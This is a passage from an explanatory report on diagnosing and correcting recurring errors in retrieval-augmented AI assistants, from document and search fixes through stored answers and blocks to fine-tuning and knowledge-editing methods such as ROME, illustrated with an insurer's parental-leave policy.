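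The mix of causes also varies between systems. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues examined 377 wrong answers by hand to find the earliest fault in each, in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025). They attributed 43% to the search, 25% to the model, 20% to how the software had split the documents and 12% to the ranking. In an assistant for technical documentation, only 19 of 100 failing answers lacked the relevant passage, according to *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026). Many of the others got a command, field name or version number wrong. The insurer can't assume that any of these percentages apply to its own system, but it can classify and count its own errors in the same way.

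Some errors start in the source documents. The European Southern Observatory built a RAG system to answer astronomers' questions from more than 100 manuals and thousands of web pages. *ESOFinder* (Sánchez-Sáez, Reinero and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of feedback on it. In the first round, 12 support astronomers gave the system an average of 3.0 stars out of 5 and found about a third of its answers confusing or incorrect. Some of these errors came from gaps or ambiguities in the manuals.

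About 20 people took part in the second round, and their ratings averaged 3.1. The round showed that the search handled large tables poorly and that the collection contained no documents about ALMA, an array of radio telescopes. The team then redesigned the system, and the average rose to 3.84 in the third round, held in April and May 2026. That round had a broader audience, which makes the averages hard to compare. Staff from the division that had supplied most of the earlier testers gave an average of 4.08, so the new audience probably doesn't explain the rise. But the team had changed the search, the documents and the checks on answers at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings which change helped.

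### What NVIDIA learned from 495 complaints

NVIDIA's assistant serves more than 30,000 employees. Before the assistant searches, a model called a router sends each question to one of seven specialised parts, such as those for company policies or public holidays. Over three months, employees gave 729 positive and 495 negative ratings, and Shukla and colleagues tried to trace the negative ones to a component.

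The paper attributes 26 of the 495 complaints to the router. For example, the router sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part of the system that handles public holidays. The paper attributes about 3% to the model that rewrites questions, which had expanded RESS, the company's abbreviation for Real Estate and Site Services, to "Resource Planning". It calls routing and rewriting the two dominant sources of failure, but it puts the other 91.5% of complaints in a category called "other".

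The team retrained these two components. The new router has 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion and takes 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26, but its accuracy stayed at 96%. Rewriting accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5% on questions that a language model had generated from four real examples. The questions about Canada and RESS now work. Neither accuracy figure shows whether employees got fewer wrong answers overall.

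The router may also have scored well while still making many of the errors it was meant to correct. At most 32 of the 685 questions in the data were corrected ones, and 40% of the data was used for testing. If the corrected questions were spread evenly, the 274 test questions included about 13 of them. A router with 96% accuracy would get about 11 test questions wrong, so it could have failed most of the corrected ones.

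### When the cause stays uncertain

Ratings reveal only a small part of the errors. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found that developers at Google rated 0.6% of their exchanges with an internal coding assistant. People who give ratings are also a self-selected group, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions about ratings of Claude. Nam and colleagues got more information by having a model look for signs of satisfaction or annoyance in users' next messages. It found them in about 8% of exchanges. But these signs, like ratings, show how people feel about an answer, not whether it is correct.

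A wrong answer can have several causes, so fixing one may leave the answer unchanged. When Leung and colleagues improved how their system split documents and passed more passages to the model, total errors fell from 832 to 534, but the number their automatic classifier attributed to the model rose from 272 to about 288. Some of these may have been second faults that the first had hidden, or the extra passages may have confused the model. At the insurer, the assistant could still answer 12 after someone removes the old policy file, because the standing instructions also contain the old number. The investigator therefore has to repeat the checks after each repair.

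The checks take time, and automation isn't yet a good substitute. The classifier agreed with human annotators on the faulty stage in only 57.8% of cases. When it labelled each answer's error type ten times, all ten labels matched for fewer than half of the answers. At NVIDIA, a language model flagged 140 questions as wrongly routed, but only 32 were. The paper reports the model's success rate as 77%, but that figure is the share of its flags that were false alarms.

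Models can also be poor at recognising a successful repair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a judge model pairs of revised answers, only one of which fixed the user's problem. On real chats, the judge chose that answer in 34% of pairs from the larger model and 54% of pairs from the smaller one.

Sometimes the log is incomplete. NVIDIA's privacy rules restricted the storage of full questions and answers, which limited the analysis. If the prompt wasn't saved, the insurer can only ask the question again with today's documents, and a correct answer won't show what went wrong in March. Keeping document versions and search results without the employee's name would preserve much of the evidence, although a question about leave may itself reveal that someone is pregnant.

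With a closed model, the insurer can't investigate beyond the prompt. Even a provider with full access to the weights needs a lot of resources to trace an answer to what the model has learned, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), and examining only some of the weights can give contradictory results. The insurer can still show that a prompt containing only the question and the correct policy produces "12 weeks" in ten out of ten runs, and send that prompt to the provider as evidence of a reproducible fault.

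## Which mistakes can be corrected without changing the model?

The insurer can correct many recurring errors without changing the model's weights, even when the provider keeps the model closed. It can change the model's input, or bypass the model and supply the answer another way. The remedies below range from editing one document to blocking a whole topic.

| Remedy | Fault it suits | Who usually makes the change |
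|---|---|---|
| Correct or retire a document | The source is wrong or out of date | The department that owns the policy |
| Adjust the search or ranking | The right passage exists but doesn't reach the prompt | The IT department |
| Store an approved answer | A common question with a short answer keeps failing | The policy's owner and the project team |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | The model misreads a term or a passage | The project team |
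| Add a rule or program | The answer depends on conditions or a calculation | A programmer and the policy's owner |
| Block the topic | Nothing else works yet, or an error would do serious harm | The policy's owner and the help desk |

### Retiring the old policy

If last year's leave policy ranks above the new one in search results, the personnel department should remove the old file from the collection. The software must also delete the passages it extracted from that file, because the assistant searches those passages rather than the file itself. The department may still need a copy, since the old policy could apply to someone whose leave began before January. It can keep that copy in an archive that the assistant doesn't search.

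Leaving both the obsolete and corrected versions in the collection is risky. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI agents' stored memories, found that an obsolete statement on the topic did more harm than an unrelated one and could override a correction the search had also found.

Putting a date on each version gives little protection against outdated answers. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *ViAdminShift*, using Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which reduced the number of provinces from 63 to 34, abolished districts, and merged, renamed or divided almost all wards, the smallest local units. When the prompt contained one passage from before the reform and one from after, seven small models gave outdated answers in 14–30% of cases. Adding each passage's date lowered these rates by at most 4 percentage points.

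The large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested did much better when the prompt gave the date the old rule stopped applying. If the insurer has to keep the old policy searchable, it should therefore add a sentence such as "This rule applied until 31 December" to every passage, because a notice on the first page may end up in a different passage from the number.

This correction fails if the number remains in other documents. The "12 weeks" may also appear in a manager's list of common questions or in slides for new staff, so the department should search the whole collection for it.

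### Changing what the search finds

Sometimes the documents are right but the ranking is wrong. *SAGE* (2026) describes a test question about a man's latest health status. The collection included a record of his status changing from "Excellent" to "Poor", but it ranked outside the top ten results. An older record of an improvement in his health ranked fourth, and the model answered "Highly Positive".

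The insurer's IT department could add "parental leave" to the description of the new policy, which only uses the term "family leave". Mercier and colleagues did similar work at Ontario Power Generation, where they added plain descriptions to database fields and matched engineers' terms to those in vendor manuals. They consider this the strongest influence on answer quality, but they compared the complete assistant with manual searching, so their figures don't isolate the effect of this work. A quicker fix for the insurer is a line of code that replaces "parental leave" with "family leave" before each search.

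The department could also rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on search results with one current and two outdated documents. Outdated documents then overturned correct answers less often, with the rate falling by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. A file's date often records only when someone last saved it, so a clerk who corrects a typing error in the old policy would make it the newest. The ranking should use the date a policy takes effect.

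Passing more passages to the model can include a policy that ranks ninth, but it also keeps the old file in the prompt. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, larger prompts lowered accuracy even when they contained the latest statement.

### When the model has the right passage and still gets it wrong

When a retrieved passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the model may follow either, and a better search won't help if the model doesn't use the passage.

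In Phan and Nguyen's tests, the seven small models still gave the outdated answer in 2–19% of cases when given only the passage from after the reform. Five other models, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so in 0–0.8%. These five had already learned of the reform in training, but they also differed from the small models in size or provider, so that knowledge may not fully explain their lower rates.

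In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. If the model had already answered from memory in the same conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and to about 71% for the best-known facts. Because the sentences were false, the experiment measures how readily a model defers to a text, not how well it uses a correct one. Still, it suggests that an employee who pastes the new policy into a chat after a wrong answer may have less success than one who pastes it into a new chat.

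Well-known facts were also harder to override in *KARLA* (2026). A model with altered facts in its prompt used them correctly 87.3% of the time overall, but only 77.8% for the most popular subjects.

The project team can tell the model which source to use. When Jeripity Venkata's prompt said to answer only from the document, all five models he tested did so every time. *Task Matters* (2025), however, found that models did worse when a passage contradicted what they had learned, even with such an instruction. The instruction also makes outdated documents more dangerous. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

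Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed rule works well everywhere. They score a system by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If π is the share of retrieved passages that are right, a fixed rule has the average score

S(π) = π × S(right passages) + (1 − π) × S(wrong passages)

In their test on public facts, methods that mostly followed the passages scored between 64 and 72 when the passages were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Answering from memory alone scored about −1 in both cases. A rule that scores 68 with right passages and −65 with wrong ones would average about 61 if 95% of the passages were right, but only 1.5 if half were.

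Pham and Tran built a system that estimates how sure the model is of each fact it remembers and lets the deployer set π. When they set π correctly, the system beat the best fixed rule by up to 26 points. The advantage disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, as it usually does for a company's private rules. The insurer therefore has more to gain from keeping its documents current, which raises π and makes it sensible to instruct the model to follow them.

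### An approved answer for the wrong person

If the model still answers "12 weeks" when given the right policy, the insurer can bypass the model for that question. The personnel department writes an approved answer, "16 weeks", and stores it with the question. The system compares the embedding of each new question with the stored question's embedding and returns the approved answer if their similarity is above a threshold.

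The difficulty is deciding which questions the answer covers. Suppose employees of the insurer get 16 weeks but agency staff, who work there under contract with another firm, still get 12. The stored question is "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?", and the similarity scores are invented:

| New question | Asked by | Correct answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many weeks of parental leave do I get? | Agency worker | 12 | 1.00 |
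| How many weeks of parental leave do agency staff get? | Employee | 12 | 0.92 |
| How long is parental leave? | Employee | 16 | 0.88 |
| How much time off do I get with a new baby? | Employee | 16 | 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the system recognises both of the employees' own questions but also returns 16 for both questions about agency staff. A threshold of 0.95 avoids the mistake in the second row, but misses both paraphrases and still gives the agency worker the wrong number. No threshold can correct her answer, because her question is identical to the stored one.

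The system must identify whom the question is about. It could look up the user's employment category, but that would fail in the second row, where an employee asks on behalf of agency staff. A safer design uses the category only when the question mentions nobody else, and prompts the user to clarify when it is unclear whom the question is about. Alternatively, the approved answer can include both numbers and the group each applies to.

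Stored answers also go out of date. If leave rises to 18 weeks and someone updates the policy but not the stored answer, the assistant will keep giving the 16-week answer that the department approved.

### One more line in the prompt

Adding an instruction to the prompt is often the fastest repair. For example, the project team adds "Parental leave is 16 weeks for employees and 12 for agency staff", and the model receives it with every later question. This suits a misread term, or an urgent correction while the department repairs the document. However, the model may apply the instruction when a question is worded one way and fail to apply it when the wording changes.

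The position of the date in the prompt matters too. Phan and Nguyen found that many models knew about Vietnam's provincial reform but still gave the old provinces when asked plain questions. With reasoning switched off and today's date in the standing instructions, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Writing "as of" and the date in the question reduced such answers in all eight models compared. But with two other models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, a date in the question lowered accuracy by around 20 points on places whose province had not changed. Phan and Nguyen devised the comparison of positions after seeing their main results, so it needs to be repeated on other material.

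Correcting a mistake by adding an instruction makes the prompt longer. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include certain words, with one instruction per word. At 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%. Newer models may do better, and few assistants have 500 instructions, but a team that adds an instruction after every complaint should expect the model to miss some instructions.

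### Corrections that become programs

Answers that depend on conditions are better computed by ordinary code. As with the travel policy, code could work out the weeks of leave from the employment category and start date. This fails when the code applies a rule to a case its author didn't have in mind.

In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and this failure. Their system answers questions about a table of 159 cancer immunotherapy trial records. Some questions ask for a value that the table implies but doesn't contain, such as which protein a drug targets. The system selects the trials with a database query, then derives the value for each trial with a short program, or with a language model if it has no suitable program.

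The researchers used 299 of 1,500 such questions for corrections and the other 1,201 for testing. They simulated an expert by supplying the correct answers to the 299. The system grouped these corrections into families of similar questions, and a language model wrote programs to reproduce them. If a family had at least six distinct values, the system held back 30% and accepted a program only if it matched at least 90% of the values used to write it and at least 90% of those held back. The system learned 24 programs this way.

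On the 1,201 test questions, the accuracy of individual derived values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. The researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials to check that the programs weren't just reproducing the corrected values. Accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

They also report F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct, and recall is the share of required values that the system returned correctly:

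F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question requires ten values and the system returns eight, six of them correct, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 67%. A system can't get a high F1 by returning only its few highest-confidence values, or by returning everything.

Average F1 rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. Questions about dosing schedules improved most, from 21.0% to 93.1%. But on 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9%. The system had reused a program learned for a neighbouring family of questions.

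The checks on the programs could not prevent this because they tested whether a program reproduced the values in its own family, not whether the system would apply it to another. The damage was also hard to see in the average, which the collapse on 17 questions lowered by only about 1.3 points. Similarly, the agency worker is told "16 weeks" because the system applies a correct rule to the wrong case.

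Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each learned rule. That expert should also test the rule on similar questions that it should not affect. How much work this takes is unknown, because no clinician used the system. The study also covers only one table, and the developers had access to the questions while building the system.

Their system accepts approximate spellings of most terms in the table but requires an exact match for trial names and identifiers, because one character can distinguish two studies. The insurer could similarly let staff describe leave in their own words but require an exact match for the employment category.

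### Sending the question to a person

If no remedy works yet, the insurer can block the topic and send questions about it to the personnel department. Blocking also makes sense where a single error could have serious consequences, as with the customer's heart condition.

Code should block unsuitable requests before they reach the model. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used fixed patterns to recognise such requests, including those for clinical advice. Their check blocked all 36 unsuitable prompts and let through all 10 suitable ones. But they wrote these prompts alongside the check, so real users may phrase requests in ways that it misses.

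Asking the model to decline when unsure is less dependable. An outdated leave policy is a misleading passage, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on such passages with instructions to decline when unsure. Of the answers the models still gave, 59.6% repeated the planted error and only 4.3% were correct.

A block has the same problem of scope as a stored answer. A filter for "parental leave" misses "time off with a new baby" and stops someone who only wants the application form. Staff also have to answer the blocked questions. If 500 people ask about leave in a year and each reply takes ten minutes, the department spends about 83 hours replying. The person who replies needs the current policy too, or the employee may hear "12 weeks" again.

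### Fixes built on fixes

Each of these corrections can make sense on its own and still cause problems later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a paper from Google, describes correction cascades, in which a team that has a model for one problem adapts it to a slightly different one by training a second model to correct its output. Someone may later add a third model to correct the second. Each correction depends on the behaviour of the model beneath it, so improving that model can make the whole system worse.

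Search rules and stored answers can create the same dependence. Suppose the IT department adds the line of code that replaces "parental leave" with "family leave". The assistant now finds the new policy and answers 16 weeks. Months later, the personnel department improves the policy by changing the term to "parental leave" in the title and text, because that is what staff call it. The code still searches for "family leave", so the policy drops down the ranking and the answer is wrong again. The project team doesn't know about the code and stores an approved answer of 16 weeks. When leave rises to 18 weeks, the personnel department updates the policy correctly, but the assistant still gives employees the stored answer.

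To avoid this, the insurer should repair the earliest fault it can and then remove the temporary fixes that the repair makes unnecessary. Sculley and colleagues make a similar recommendation for models, which is to teach the original model to distinguish the cases or build a separate one for the new problem. The insurer also has to test other answers after each change, since removing an old fix can break something that depends on it.

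### Who owns the documents and the corrections

In the insurer's cascade, three teams acted without knowing what the others had done. Mercier and colleagues address this in their plan for expanding the Ontario pilot, which names three roles:

- A corpus steward is responsible for how documents enter the collection, for the information attached to them and for keeping the collection up to date.
- An evaluation steward maintains the test questions and the marking rules, and tracks the results over time.
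- An operations owner decides when a change goes live and handles incidents.

In the pilot, the team first put updated documents into a separate copy of the system. They ran a fixed set of questions on that copy and moved the documents into the live system only if the results were good enough. They also checked for duplicates and missing information, such as a document's source. Mercier and colleagues report that this reduced new errors from document updates, but they don't say by how much. The pilot didn't test the three roles described in the plan.

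A corpus steward can see that a procedure is three years old but may not know whether engineers still follow it. The insurer therefore also needs someone in the personnel department who is responsible for what the leave policy says and for withdrawing old versions.

Each correction also needs an owner. The insurer can keep a register of every search rule, stored answer, added instruction, program and block that records the fault each one works around, the people it applies to, its owner and its review date. When leave rises from 16 to 18 weeks, the personnel department can look up every correction that still contains "16".

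## Can a mistake be corrected inside the model?

Stored answers, search rules and blocks all leave the model unchanged. But sometimes the fault is in the model, which still answers "12 weeks" when given only the question and the correct policy. If the insurer has moved its assistant to an openly published model and now holds the weights, it can train the model further on the right answer. It can also use knowledge editing, which changes a small part of the weights to change the model's answer about one fact. Either method can usually produce "16 weeks" for the exact question the insurer corrected. It is much harder to get that answer for every wording of the question without making other answers wrong.

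### Training on the corrected answer

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. The insurer writes questions about parental leave with the answer "16 weeks". Training software calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer, works out how to change each weight to raise that probability, applies a small change and repeats. The insurer wants to replace a single fact, whereas NVIDIA retrained its router to do a task better.

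Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using only the training examples. Because the same weights also contribute to other answers, such as those about sick leave, fine-tuning can change those answers too unless the insurer includes them in the training. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training destroys what a model had already learned.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They taught it 2,000 facts, one at a time, and used false ones so that it could not already know them. They then checked whether it gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and whether the true answer was still more probable for neighbouring subjects. For example, teaching the model that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine should not make it answer that other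 physicists did too.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Still prefers the true answer for neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16% | 19% | 83% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 100% | 48% | 79% |
| ROME | 100% | 99% | 79% |

Plain fine-tuning made every correction but got almost 90% of the neighbouring prompts wrong. Limiting how far each weight could move protected those prompts, but the new fact carried over to fewer than half of the reworded prompts. ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, did well on all three measures.

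A company that fine-tunes can reduce the damage by including examples of answers that should stay the same in the training data. It can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA still changes the model's behaviour, but the company can restore the original model by removing the additional weights.

### Editing one fact with ROME

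To decide where ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) should edit a model, Meng and colleagues ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle", and recorded its internal activity. They then added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which often stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run, restoring one piece of the recorded activity at a time to see which piece made the model answer "Seattle" again.

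Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single piece, in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that parts of the middle layers work like a memory. In this memory, a list of numbers called a key, k, represents the subject. A matrix of weights, W, turns the key into a second list, the value v, which represents what the model associates with the subject, so Wk = v.

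ROME changes what this memory returns for one subject:

1. It runs the subject's name through the model after about 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys. This average is k\*.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model produce the new answer when it replaces the layer's output. The search also tries to keep the model's description of what the subject is close to the original.
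3. It replaces W with a new matrix, Ŵ, that turns k\* into v\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Wk\* is the old value, so v\* − Wk\* is the change the edit requires. C is KKᵀ, where K contains many keys collected from Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The sign ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the required change divided by a single number so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row (a rank-one matrix), so it shifts the output for every key along the same line, by different amounts.

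### A worked case in two dimensions

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how an edit affects other facts. Let C be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and let W double the first number of a key and keep the second. The fact we want to edit has the key (1, 0), so its current value is (2, 0). We want to change that value to (5, 0).

The required change is (5, 0) − (2, 0) = (3, 0). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (3, 0), and the new matrix multiplies the first number by 5 instead of 2.

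| Key | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (2, 0) | (5, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8), an unrelated fact | (1.2, 0.8) | (3, 0.8) | (1.8, 0) |
| (0, 1), another unrelated fact | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | none |

The unrelated fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change because its key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6. The fact with the key (0, 1) stays the same because its key has no overlap. Whether this partial change makes an answer wrong depends on the later layers and on how strongly the model favoured the right token.

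C reduces such leaks for keys that are common in the sample text. If the sample in this example contained the key (0.6, 0.8) nine more times, the leak would fall from 60% to about 9%. But Wikipedia rarely mentions an insurer's internal forms and job grades, so the insurer would do better to calculate C from its own documents.

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a research tool. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, so a model edited to give a new location for the Space Needle may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's landmark. They did not study numerical knowledge, such as "12 weeks". Their scores also compare only two probabilities, so a model could assign "16" a higher probability than "12" and still write something else.

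### What an edit should change

Researchers judge an edit by how the model then answers other questions as well as the corrected one. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) formally define the first three properties below in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*. The examples come from the insurer.

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the question that the insurer corrected.
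- **Generalisation:** it gives the new answer to other wordings, such as "How much time off do I get with a new baby?"
- **Locality:** it gives the same answers as before to unrelated questions, such as how many days of sick leave an employee gets.
- **Ripple effects:** an edit affects connected facts. Some of these should change, since an employee who starts her leave on 1 March now returns on 21 June instead of 24 May. Others should not, since agency staff still get 12 weeks.

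An edit can do well on one measure and badly on another. An edit that made the model reply "16 weeks" to every question would have perfect reliability and generalisation, but an employee asking about sick leave would get the wrong answer.

### From 96% to 39%

By 2025, many editing methods had nearly perfect scores for reliability. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods could correct mistakes that models really make. They built QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three widely used question sets, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. One question asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married.

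Researchers tried six editing methods on three small open models, starting again from the original model for each edit. The edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat answered an average of 38.5% of the corrected questions correctly, and the average across all three models was 38.9%. When the researchers scored the same edits the way earlier studies had, the average was about 96%.

The older tests gave the model help that no user can give. Under a procedure called teacher forcing, the testing software shows the model the correct answer up to a given point and has it predict only the next token. Suppose the right answer is "sixteen weeks of paid leave" and the model begins with "twelve". The software counts one error, replaces "twelve" with "sixteen" and has the model predict the next word. The model can then easily continue with "weeks of paid leave" and get four of the five words right, although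 an employee would have read "twelve weeks".

Teacher forcing also hides anything the model would have added after the right answer, because the test ends there. In one case, the right answer was "April 1st" and the edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that checks only the first two words marks this as correct.

Yang and colleagues separated these effects using Llama-3-8b and prompts with normal task instructions. ROME's score fell from 93% to 85% when the model had to continue from its own tokens instead of the correct ones. In a comparison graded by another language model, ROME's score fell from 78% to 56% when the edited model's answers were allowed to end naturally instead of being cut off. For four of the five methods in these comparisons, cutting answers off inflated the score more than feeding in the correct tokens did. The older tests also reused the wording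 of the edit and gave credit for partly correct answers.

The realistic score may be a little harsh, because some edited models gave the right name and then kept repeating it, which is a fault but not a false answer. But an employee would see the whole output, so the realistic test is a better guide for the insurer.

### After a thousand corrections

A company would keep finding mistakes, so it would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another and then tested the result. The ranges below cover the models they tried.

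| Method | How it works | Corrected questions answered rightly | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tunes part of the model | 23–53% | 0.4–20% |
| WISE | Stores edits in additional weights | 6–20% | 0.3–18% |
| GRACE | Stores edits in a separate memory | 1.5–2.2% | 100% |
| ROME | Makes rank-one changes to one layer | 0.1% | 0–3% |
| MEMIT | Extends ROME to several layers and many facts | 0–0.2% | 0% |
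| MEND | Uses a second network to predict the changes | 0% | 0% |

FT-M did best, averaging 40.5%, while the other five methods averaged about 3%. But FT-M also ruined most of the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all of those answers but made almost none of the corrections. None of the six methods would be usable in the insurer's assistant after 1,000 corrections.

Later edits also damage earlier ones. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to edit 100 questions in five batches of 20. Success on the first batch started high and fell sharply as they added the others. For the insurer, correcting an answer about expenses could therefore bring back "12 weeks" even though no one had changed the leave policy.

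### Half a million changes from Wikidata

The insurer also needs to know whether editing works better than the alternatives. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared it with retrieval and fine-tuning. The test, WikiBigEdit, contains 506,035 question-answer pairs generated from changes made between February and July 2024 to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers updated five open models in eight rounds.

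ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE did not collapse, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model.

Retrieval did best, answering the updated questions almost perfectly and reaching 79% on reworded versions and 66% on versions written in the style of a pirate, detective or other character. Each answer took at most twice as long. The test favoured retrieval because its memory held the same questions and answers used for the updates. A handbook doesn't contain employees' questions paired with answers, so the insurer can expect more search failures.

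Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combine two updated facts. For example, identifying the maker of the product that podcasts are named after requires knowing that the name comes from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The search found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

Fine-tuning with LoRA worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but performance eventually fell to the level of the unedited model or below. The researchers got more stable results by merging the newly trained weights with the previous ones after each round, giving one set a weight of 0.25. Merging remained effective across all eight rounds with little forgetting, and it outperformed the specialised editing methods without slowing answers. The insurer has far fewer than 100,000 corrections, so its main reason to prefer retrieval is that someone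 can read, date and remove the document behind an answer.

### Do newer methods answer the criticism?

Some researchers now claim that they can edit a model indefinitely. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the methods surviving long series of edits share a step called lifelong normalisation. For each correction, an editing method calculates how a layer's output should move. Part of this movement is common to most corrections, and adding it thousands of times pushes the whole model off course. The normalisation step removes the common part:

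z̃ = (z − m) / σ

Here z is a number calculated for the current correction, m is the average of that number over all corrections so far, and σ is its standard deviation. The result, z̃, mostly reflects what is specific to this correction, so corrections interfere less with one another. The average also becomes more accurate as corrections accumulate, so early corrections can help later ones.

StableEdit, the method that Ma and colleagues built on this idea, starts with practice edits to get reliable averages. After about 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, Llama-3-8B scored 72.4% on the edited questions, compared with 24.9% before editing. The 24.9% may be too low, since the unedited model scored 35.5% on reworded versions of the same questions. StableEdit also kept the model's performance on five general language tasks close to the original over 30,000 edits, while performance fell rapidly under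 methods without the normalisation step.

This is a serious answer to the finding that models collapse after many edits, but it does not address the criticism of how researchers score the results. Ma and colleagues kept the usual token-matching scores to compare their method with earlier ones. They acknowledge that these scores may miss whether an edit really worked, and they leave this question to future work. The 72.4% therefore does not show how many complete answers a user would find correct.

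StableEdit raised Llama-3-8B's score on unrelated questions from 39% to 54%. Correcting one fact shouldn't improve a model's knowledge of a different one, so the edits may have partly trained the model to answer in the form the test requires.

LightEdit, the method from Jung and colleagues, avoids damaging the model's weights by not changing them. It stores corrections in an external memory, and a small model decides whether any of them is relevant to the question. If one is, the software adds it to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. LightEdit averaged 97% for reliability, generalisation and locality on ZsRE, a standard set of editing questions. But ZsRE is also one of the sets on which Yang and colleagues saw average reliability fall from 96% to 44% under realistic marking, so LightEdit needs testing under realistic marking too. The method could also fail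 when the old and new answers begin with the same token, as "12 weeks" and "12 months" do.

### How errors spread from well-known facts

Even a successful correction can damage other facts that nobody tested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, looked for such damage in a network of 432,562 facts, where two facts are connected if they share a person, place or other entity. They used LoRA to teach four recent open models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then asked each model questions it had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five connections away from the false ones.

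Across the four models, about 36% of these answers became wrong. Facts were more vulnerable if they shared their answer with many other facts in the network. Updating one of these facts also generally spread more errors, although the pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Similar names explained little of the damage, since fewer than 1% of the pairs had very similar ones.

At the insurer, "the personnel department" might be a popular answer, because it handles leave, sickness, pensions and contracts. If the insurer moves pensions to another department and fine-tunes the model on that change, it should also test whether the model still names the right department for leave, sickness and contracts. Zhang and colleagues suggest including a small set of popular facts in the training, and report that this reduces forgetting.

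This study comes closer to Yang and colleagues' standard because it compares the model's answers with the correct ones and allows for alternative names. However, it counts an update as successful if the new answer scores highest among a list of candidates, so it is better evidence about damage than about whether corrections work. The 36% figure is for false facts taught with 150 examples each, and a company making one true correction might cause less damage.

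### When the provider keeps the weights

With a closed model, the insurer can't use ROME or StableEdit, because both require access to the model's internal activity and permission to change its weights. It can send the provider the prompt that reliably produces "12 weeks", but the provider has little reason to edit a model shared by thousands of customers for one company's leave policy. If the number comes from a public fact that has changed, such as a legal minimum, other customers will have the same problem, so a correction is more likely.

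Some providers offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and gets a private version of the model but still can't see the weights. The insurer would then have to judge the new version entirely by its answers. It should ask the corrected question in several wordings that were not in the training examples, ask about neighbouring topics such as sick leave and agency staff, and repeat its general test. It should also let the model write complete answers rather than score it with teacher forcing, which doesn't reflect how customers use the model.

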